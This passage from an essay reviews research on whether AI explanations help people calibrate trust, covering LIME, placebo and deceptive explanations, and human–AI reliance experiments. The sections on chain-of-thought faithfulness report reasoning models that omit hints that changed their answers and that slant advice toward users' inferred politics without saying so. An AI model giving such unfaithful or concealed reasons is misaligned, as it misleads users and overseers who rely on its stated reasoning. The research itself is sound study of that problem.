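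Here *f* is the system, *G* is a family of simple models, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum runs over the variants *z*, and π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² ÷ σ²) is the weight of a variant at distance *D* from the original. The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

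An invented applicant has a missed payment and a new job, and the bank's program estimates her risk of default at 80 per cent. With only two facts to remove, there are four possible applications, including her own, whereas LIME normally samples thousands of variants. If *D* is the number of facts changed and σ is set so that one change halves the weight, two changes reduce it to a sixteenth.

| Application | Program's estimate | Weight | Simple model's estimate | Error in points |
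|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job (the applicant) | 80% | 1 | 82% | +2 |
| Missed payment, steady job | 70% | 0.5 | 66% | −4 |
| No missed payment, new job | 62% | 0.5 | 58% | −4 |
| No missed payment, steady job | 10% | 0.0625 | 42% | +32 |

The best-fitting simple model starts at 42 per cent and adds 24 points for a missed payment and 16 for a new job. LIME's explanation to the loan officer would therefore list the missed payment as the most important factor. The simple model is within four points of the program for the applicant and for anyone who differs from her in one respect, but it is 32 points off for someone with neither problem. This difference comes from the weights; if all four applications counted equally, the simple model would be 10.5 points off on each.

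The explanation fits poorly for people unlike this applicant, which matters if the officer generalizes from it. In this program, a missed payment or the lack of a steady job raises risk almost as much alone as both do together. Removing the missed payment lowers this applicant's risk by 18 points, but it would lower the risk of someone with a steady job by 60. An officer who concludes that a missed payment adds about 24 points will badly misjudge how the program treats a customer with a steady job.

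Even the small errors can matter. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 60 per cent. The simple model predicts that without the missed payment the applicant's risk would be 58 per cent, so she would get the loan. The program predicts 62 per cent and would still refuse her. A correct counterfactual would change both facts.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a system may behave so irregularly, even close to the case in question, that no simple model is faithful to it. They suggest measuring the fit on variants of that case and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can express. If a program labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. However, when Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models simple enough for them to see which words mattered, it found more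 than 90 per cent of those words on average.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations could correct people's trust in a bad system. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to label a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

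The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf pictured without snow and a husky pictured with snow. The students then said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Afterwards they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered again.

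| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here every step of the argument for explanation seems to hold. The explanations were faithful, the students understood them and recognised the fault, and most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped doing so. But the students already knew about this type of fault from their studies, and a patch of snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant. There was also no good classifier for comparison, so the experiment cannot rule out that explanations made the students more suspicious of any classifier, including a good one.

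A second example from the same paper shows how a faithful explanation can guard against over-trusting a system with excellent test results. A program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism was right 94 per cent of the time on test data from the same collection as its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

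### Why a language model's reasons may not be its reasons

LIME obtains its explanation by experimenting on the system. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the language model instead generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the text so far. The model has learned what good explanations look like, but nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the calculation that produced the answer.

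Reasoning models seem more promising because they write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates its answer from all the text that precedes it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the user's question can too, and something in the question can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint in the question might do this. The hint might lead to one plainly illogical step, or it might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. If the bias builds up gradually, there may be no single step where the model could naturally mention the hint.

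Training can make the problem worse. Developers have often trained chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suspected that such scoring favours tidy reasons over true ones. They had no access to companies' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. Both responses in each pair gave an answer caused by a hint in the question, but only one acknowledged the hint's influence. GPT-4o generally preferred the response that did not. This evidence is indirect, but the mechanism is plausible. A response that says "I chose B because a professor did" looks worse than one with a confident argument for B, and a scorer that sees only the response cannot tell that the argument is invented.

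### How often reasoning models leave out what changed their answer

Researchers usually cannot know the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a second model checks the first model's reasoning for a statement that the hint affected its answer.

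Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary language models. When a Stanford professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence in 59 per cent of cases, Google's Gemini model in 68 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen model in 47 per cent. The best ordinary model did so in 13 per cent. The reasoning models acknowledged less conspicuous hints less often. When a black square marked the correct answer in a series of worked examples and then marked the suggested option, they acknowledged its influence in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. If a user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that this was why it had changed its answer.

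Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, most of them newer, on 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. Acknowledgement was most common, at 79.4 per cent, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. It was 53.9 per cent for an expert's opinion and 35.5 per cent when the model was told that it had given the hinted answer before. The models therefore acknowledged social pressure and consistency least often, although both are common in ordinary conversation.

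Most users read the answer and not the chain of thought, and many companies show only a summary of the chain of thought. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Counting words is a crude method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even if the model has written about it at length in its chain of thought.

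In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the work of an AI agent. They asked 15 openly available models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material the model received through a software tool, such as emails or notes. It either stated the user's preference outright or left the model to infer it.

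They then took the answers that followed the user's preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded one less often when the evidence of the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, with no tailoring to record. Gema and colleagues tried to limit this by counting only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. If the finding holds for commercial assistants, one that reads a user's inbox could slant its advice towards her politics and leave them out of the reasons it gives her.

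These percentages depend on how each study was done as well as on the model. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, but cites an earlier study in which Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39 per cent. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient standard for acknowledgement may explain the difference. Judging Young's transcripts by a different procedure also raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The higher figures therefore do not prove that models have become more honest. It is safer to conclude that omissions are common under every method, and that their frequency depends on the model and the type of influence.

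### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model performs a vast number of operations, and any readable account must leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer.

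The first kind of evidence comes from applying other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One such test replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changes, which would show that the reasoning mattered. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed another test. The second kind comes from having each model answer the same question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Google's small Gemma model mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. The researchers argue that a model which sometimes mentions the hint is being selective when it leaves it out.

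The second result is less reassuring for users than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one attempt. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of 16 attempts did so (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Repetition also made little difference when the hint was a black square or a hidden answer key, so selectivity does not seem to explain those omissions.

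Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation false, but users need more than true statements to calibrate their trust. Suppose that a bank's program refuses an applicant because of both her missed payment and her postcode, and would have approved her with a different postcode. An explanation that cites only the missed payment states a real reason, but the loan officer cannot use it to discover that the program wrongly relied on her postcode. For calibrating trust, a faithful explanation must include any factor that would change the user's judgment of the output, and the planted hints are such factors.

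### Empty and misleading explanations can still raise trust

In a well-known psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93 per cent agreed when given an empty one (having to make copies). Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

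One group of ten participants received no explanations. Another received placebo explanations, such as being told that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third was told how the algorithm supposedly used the details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain it was.

| | No explanation | Placebo | "Real" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
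| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo did almost as well as the real explanation, although six people in the real-explanation group agreed *strongly* that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group. Neither explanation was faithful, because the app calculated nothing and showed everyone prepared meals. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing their significance. The placebo also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

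Other experiments suggest that explanations do not always raise trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those given explanations designed to be plausible but unfaithful were less likely to follow the AI than those given none. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

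These results are consistent with each other if people respond to how sensible an explanation seems. That would make it harder for people to calibrate their trust, because a faithful explanation of a good system can look strange, while an author can make an invented one look as sensible as they like.

For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a program to advise judges on bail. It relied on race and gender, which law students had unanimously said such a program should not use. They produced three explanations of the program, each a set of simple rules that imitated its outputs. They showed each of 41 of these students either the program's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the program enough to deploy it.

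| What the students saw | Agreement with the program's outputs | Would trust the program |
|---|---|---|
| The program's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Criminal history here means previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The students had considered these most relevant, but the actual program used neither. The last explanation therefore hid the factors the program used and showed others in their place, yet it matched the program's output in 98.2 per cent of cases. The groups had only about ten students each, but a difference between 9 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. A warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes did not prevent the difference.

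Such an explanation is possible because facts about people are correlated. If postcode closely follows race, rules based on postcode will give nearly the same results as rules based on race. Agreement with a system's outputs is often called *fidelity*, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. To tell the two sets of rules apart, someone must change a defendant's race, leave everything else the same and see whether the output changes. A user who can ask questions may get closer to this test. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations, including how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the program.

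Language models make it easy to produce persuasive but false explanations. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that such explanations can keep people's trust in wrong answers close to their trust in right ones.

### Whether it matters if anyone meant to deceive

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but designers can also mislead them by accident. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) distinguish *dark patterns*, designs intended to trick users, from *pitfalls*, which harm users unintentionally. Their example is an experiment in which people watched three robots cross a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was.

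The researchers had not expected these numbers to impress anyone. But participants with a background in AI associated them with logical thinking and believed they could use them later, even if they could not understand them now. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The numbers were faithful, since they were the robot's actual estimates, but they still produced unwarranted trust, so faithfulness alone does not protect users from it.

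The designer's intention makes no difference to a person who over-trusts a system, but it does affect the remedy. A designer who has misled users by accident, through a pitfall, can discover the problem by testing the explanation on users and will want to correct it. Ehsan and Riedl recommend such testing, along with explanations that make people stop and think. A deceptive designer can use the same tests to find the most deceptive explanation, so only outside scrutiny is likely to help. A pitfall can also become a dark pattern if a company learns that meaningless numbers raise trust and keeps them.

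An explanation can deceive even if every statement in it is true and could pass a test of faithfulness. Greene and colleagues imagine a market in which companies sell advertising next to explanations, so that a rejected job applicant who learns that she lacked Python also sees an advertisement for a Python course. Several counterfactuals may be true of the same decision, and the company would have a financial reason to show whichever attracted the highest bid. It might also add unnecessary factors to an explanation to interest more advertisers.

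Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app could show an empty explanation as a placeholder until it knows enough about a new user to give a real one. This seems acceptable only if the placeholder does not raise trust, and their own experiment suggests that it would. Their proposal that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation, is more useful. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of having any explanation for the effect of its content.

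### Using an unfaithful explanation to check an answer

A defender of language models' explanations can reply that faithfulness is the wrong standard. A teacher grading a mathematical proof checks each step and does not care how the student thought of it. Similarly, a user can check a model's arithmetic, open the source it cites or run the code it recommends. If the answer passes these checks, she has good reason to accept it, even if the model did not reach it the way its explanation describes.

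This reply is correct for answers that include all the evidence needed to check them. A valid proof, for example, leaves out nothing that could make its conclusion false. But a recommendation to refuse a loan, hire a candidate or choose a treatment depends on weighing everything relevant. Every reason the model gives may be correct while the consideration that should have reversed the decision is missing. The user then has to look for what the explanation omits, and the explanation may draw her attention away from it.

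A successful check supports trust in the answer that was checked but not in the next one, as with the loan officer who looks up a missed payment that the program never used. The reply also assumes that users check answers and can recognise errors, and we can't find out whether they do by testing the model.

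## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people read it, use it to tell sound outputs from unsound ones, and adjust their trust to match. Researchers can test this by comparing how often people follow a system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong.

Suppose that people follow a system in 60 per cent of the cases where it is right and in 40 per cent of those where it is wrong. After the designers add explanations, the figures are 80 and 60 per cent. People now rely on the system more, but they are no better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. An explanation that helped them do so would widen the gap. (In experiments that count only cases where the user's first answer and the advice differ in correctness, the gap equals RAIR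 plus RSR minus 1.)

### Early experiments with prediction models

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight experiments on this question, and in every one the AI alone did better than people with its help. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone judged 51.1 per cent of reviews correctly, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent. When the AI is so much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score, whether or not it helps them notice errors.

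In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The model was only moderately better at this than the workers, with 75 per cent of its predictions correct compared with 65 per cent of theirs. Each worker made 40 predictions and, after each one, could keep it or use the model's instead. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

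Workers who saw the model's confidence score used its predictions much more often when the score was above 80 per cent, whereas workers who did not see it used them about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people judge when to rely on the model, but did not make their final answers more accurate. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so using their own judgement instead did not help.

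In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart showing how much each fact, such as age or education, raised or lowered the prediction. They expected that no bar would stand out when the model's confidence was low, and that people would take this as a warning. But people used the model's predictions about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, just as they did without a chart. The chart group and the two comparison groups had only nine people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

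Later evidence on confidence scores is more encouraging, though they can mislead people when the model is overconfident. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested 272 people on a similar income task, using a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. People without the model scored 78 per cent on average, those who saw only its predictions 79 per cent, and those who also saw its confidence 82.5 per cent. The researchers had chosen the model's eight wrong predictions so that it was overconfident in four of them. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, those who also saw the model's confidence were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when that confidence was suitably low, but more likely to follow one when the model was overconfident.

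Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test of explanations, with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer, and the researchers compared people who saw its confidence with people who saw an explanation. The explanations were highlights of the influential words in the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

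In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant gain over confidence scores. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For example, if a beer review opens favourably but ends negatively, and the AI calls it positive and highlights the opening, a reader may stop there. In a pilot study, highlighting the words supporting each possible answer weakened this effect, presumably because it made readers consider the alternative.

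### When checking is worth the effort

Bansal and colleagues' participants could have read every review to the end, so lack of ability does not explain their mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers an account based on mental effort. Tasks vary in how much effort they take, and so does checking an explanation. An explanation that is easy enough to check can reduce over-reliance, and the paper reports evidence that it does, even without a design that forces people to stop and think.

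The reasoning resembles that of the traveller deciding whether to use a booking agent. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* the loss if the error slips through, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worth the effort when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for figures from long company reports. One figure in ten is wrong, and each error she misses takes her 20 minutes to correct later. She can check a figure by searching the report herself or by using one of two kinds of explanation.

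| How she checks a figure | Time needed | Errors she would catch | Time saved on average | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the report herself | 4 minutes | 90% | 1.8 minutes | No |
| Opens the page that the explanation cites | 1 minute | 90% | 1.8 minutes | Yes |
| Reads a long written argument for the figure | 3 minutes | 30% | 0.6 minutes | No |

Without an explanation, or with only the long argument, her best choice is to accept every figure unchecked. An experimenter would then record that she followed the system every time it was wrong, even though she had used her time sensibly. The page reference changes her behaviour because it makes checking faster without making her less likely to catch an error.

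Higher stakes have a similar effect. If each error set her back an hour, searching the report herself would save 5.4 minutes on average, so she would search it even without an explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about laboratory results, because a participant who loses a few cents for a wrong answer has little reason to check.

Improving the system can have the opposite effect. Suppose that a new version gets only one figure in 50 wrong. Opening the cited page now saves 0.36 minutes on average but still takes a minute, so she stops checking. She used to miss one of the ten errors in every hundred figures, and now she misses both of the two. She saves time overall, but twice as many wrong figures reach her reports.

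The calculation also leaves out losses to other people. If a loan officer accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, the applicant may suffer far more than the officer does. The officer may therefore check recommendations less than he should, even if the explanation makes checking fairly easy.

### How closely people read explanations

The participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* often spent very little time on the explanations. The analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They answered first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Most also saw which facts had counted most towards the AI's prediction, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or a written description.

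In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's data and the AI's advice. Of the participants tested, 87 per cent missed it. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and because they had put it in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of all cases.

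Participants spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes them least likely to study an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. Written explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched in 76.7 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. They were much more willing to accept its advice but could barely tell when they should. People with experience of AI who saw written explanations switched in 51.1 per cent of cases when it was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

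The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance. The people who saw text or bar charts also took part later than the others and got advice from a different model, so the format may not account for all of the persuasion. Overall, participants improved from 65.5 per cent correct to 72.3 per cent with the AI's help, slightly less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

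### Explanations and sources in language models' answers

Explanations of prediction models like these use charts and highlighting, or text built from the same figures. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer it gives. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports work that began with people thinking aloud as they used such answers. Three features influenced them: explanations, inconsistencies within explanations, and sources.

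Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies also reduced reliance on wrong answers. The effort-based account fits this pattern well. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still open a link and look for the claim, or notice that two sentences contradict each other. But she may need to know the right answer already to find the flaw in a consistent argument for a wrong one.

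Neither cue is fully dependable. An inconsistency can warn readers only if the model produces one, and a developer could remove that warning by training the model to write more coherent explanations without making its answers more accurate. A link helps only readers who open it, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* remarks, from the researchers' own experience, that people often notice that a source is there without paying much attention to its contents.

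### How explanations can raise trust in bad advice

An explanation might also change how people see the system as a whole, and so affect their response to every output. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

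Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to switching from a correct answer to a wrong one. All figures below are standardised, so they can be compared.

- Higher ratings for transparency went directly with fewer such mistakes (−0.255).
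- They also went with more trust in the AI's competence, which went with more mistakes (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211).
- They went with assigning more responsibility to the AI as well, and this too went with more mistakes (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).

The sum is 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent were on balance more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The direct link is negative, which means it goes with less of this error, but the other two links outweigh it.

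This pattern suggests, but does not show, that the explanations caused the mistakes. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but the ratings came from the participants. Someone may call an AI transparent, trust it and accept its advice because they already like AI. The explanations had only a small effect on perceived transparency (0.192), and multiplying this by 0.173 gives about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and following bad advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore supports a plausible account of how explanations might cause over-reliance, but does not show that they caused much of it here.

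### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

If explanations tend to push people towards accepting advice, designers could use them only when people are too reluctant to accept it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. Participants then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, which let the researchers control how often it was right.

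Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then showed some participants a *supporting explanation*, which gave reasons for the AI's answer, whenever their trust was 4 or less. Others saw a *counter-explanation*, which gave reasons the answer might be wrong, whenever their trust was above 8. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. At moments of low trust, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task. At moments of high trust, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Accuracy at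 those moments improved in every task.

Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and in one of the science tasks, people with low trust became more likely to reject correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants had seen so many convincing explanations for wrong answers that they stopped believing any explanations.

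A final experiment replaced the simulation with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, and used both kinds of explanation. It compared moments of very low or very high trust with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
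| Gap between following right and wrong advice, both groups of moments together | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Correct final answers, both groups of moments together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap almost doubled, so these people became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just accepting more or less of it. But part of the benefit may have come from having time to think. In the experiment on supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In another experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced bad decisions when trust was high.

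The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated this from the outcomes of earlier problems, but their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.509 with users' own trust ratings. Few users will want to rate their trust after every answer, and outside the laboratory users often don't find out whether the answer was right.

High trust can be justified. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, a user who rates her trust at 9 is well calibrated, and constantly giving her reasons for doubt could make her trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing the user's trust with the system's real ability. They also recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, since a company could use the same method to win over sceptics of a bad product.

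### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected either comparison, and the researchers suggested that future studies might focus on other factors.

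That advice may be too pessimistic. An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that some help and others do harm. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to find out.

Most of those experiments used older systems that chose between fixed options. Two years later, the same researchers analysed work on generative AI, which includes language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). For this paper, *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and read studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.35. This time explanations did seem to matter, because the improvement over people alone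 was significantly larger when the AI gave one (p = 0.002).

This result favors explanations, but it is weak evidence that they improve calibration. People can improve on their own performance by following a better system more often, as in the early experiments on fake reviews. Doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone would be stronger evidence that people can tell when the AI is wrong, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and that outcome. They also describe the comparison as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in the task, the participants or the strength of the AI, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

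### When explanations do help

Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to inspect pictures of electronic products for defects, which was already part of their job. Each worker saw 200 pictures, along with a reference picture of a faultless product and an AI's estimate of the quality of the product being inspected. The only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI had found a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without heatmaps.

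Heatmaps improved accuracy in both experiments. Factory workers with heatmaps scored 96.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for those without, and radiologists scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent. These figures give equal weight to accuracy on faulty and faultless cases, even though one kind was more common. Both groups with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone and did not take significantly longer than the groups without them.

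The way they improved was different, as their responses to right and wrong predictions show.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

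The factory workers followed more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, as expected if explanations help people tell the two apart. The radiologists followed more of both. The gap between how often they followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones widened by less than three points, so most of their improvement came from relying more on an AI that was usually right. They found the same proportion of lesions as before (90.4 per cent) but raised fewer false alarms.

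The difference probably lies in what people could do with the heatmap. A factory worker can compare the coloured patch with the reference picture and, using knowledge he already has, quickly see whether a component is missing or the AI has reacted to a speck of dust. A radiologist can also look at the marked area, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion, which is the difficult part of the task.

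An explanation therefore seems to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones when it lets them verify the answer using what they already know, without more effort than they are willing to make. This would account for many of the other results. Readers can verify a claim by following a link to its source, but a chart showing that education raised someone's predicted income does not let them verify the prediction, because they do not know how much education should count. The students who saw that a classifier relied on snow could recognise the fault at once because they knew that snow is not part of a wolf.

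Users' knowledge also mattered in experiments that were not mainly about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis describes one in which people used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when the AI is wrong.

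In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person changes no answer on which both agree, the two together can beat the AI only if the person is right more than half of the times they overrule it. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases, or 46 per cent. With the AI's help they were 77 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone. An explanation could have helped them beat the AI only by making them more selective about when to overrule it. Persuading them to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, could have brought them closer to 80 per cent, but not past it.

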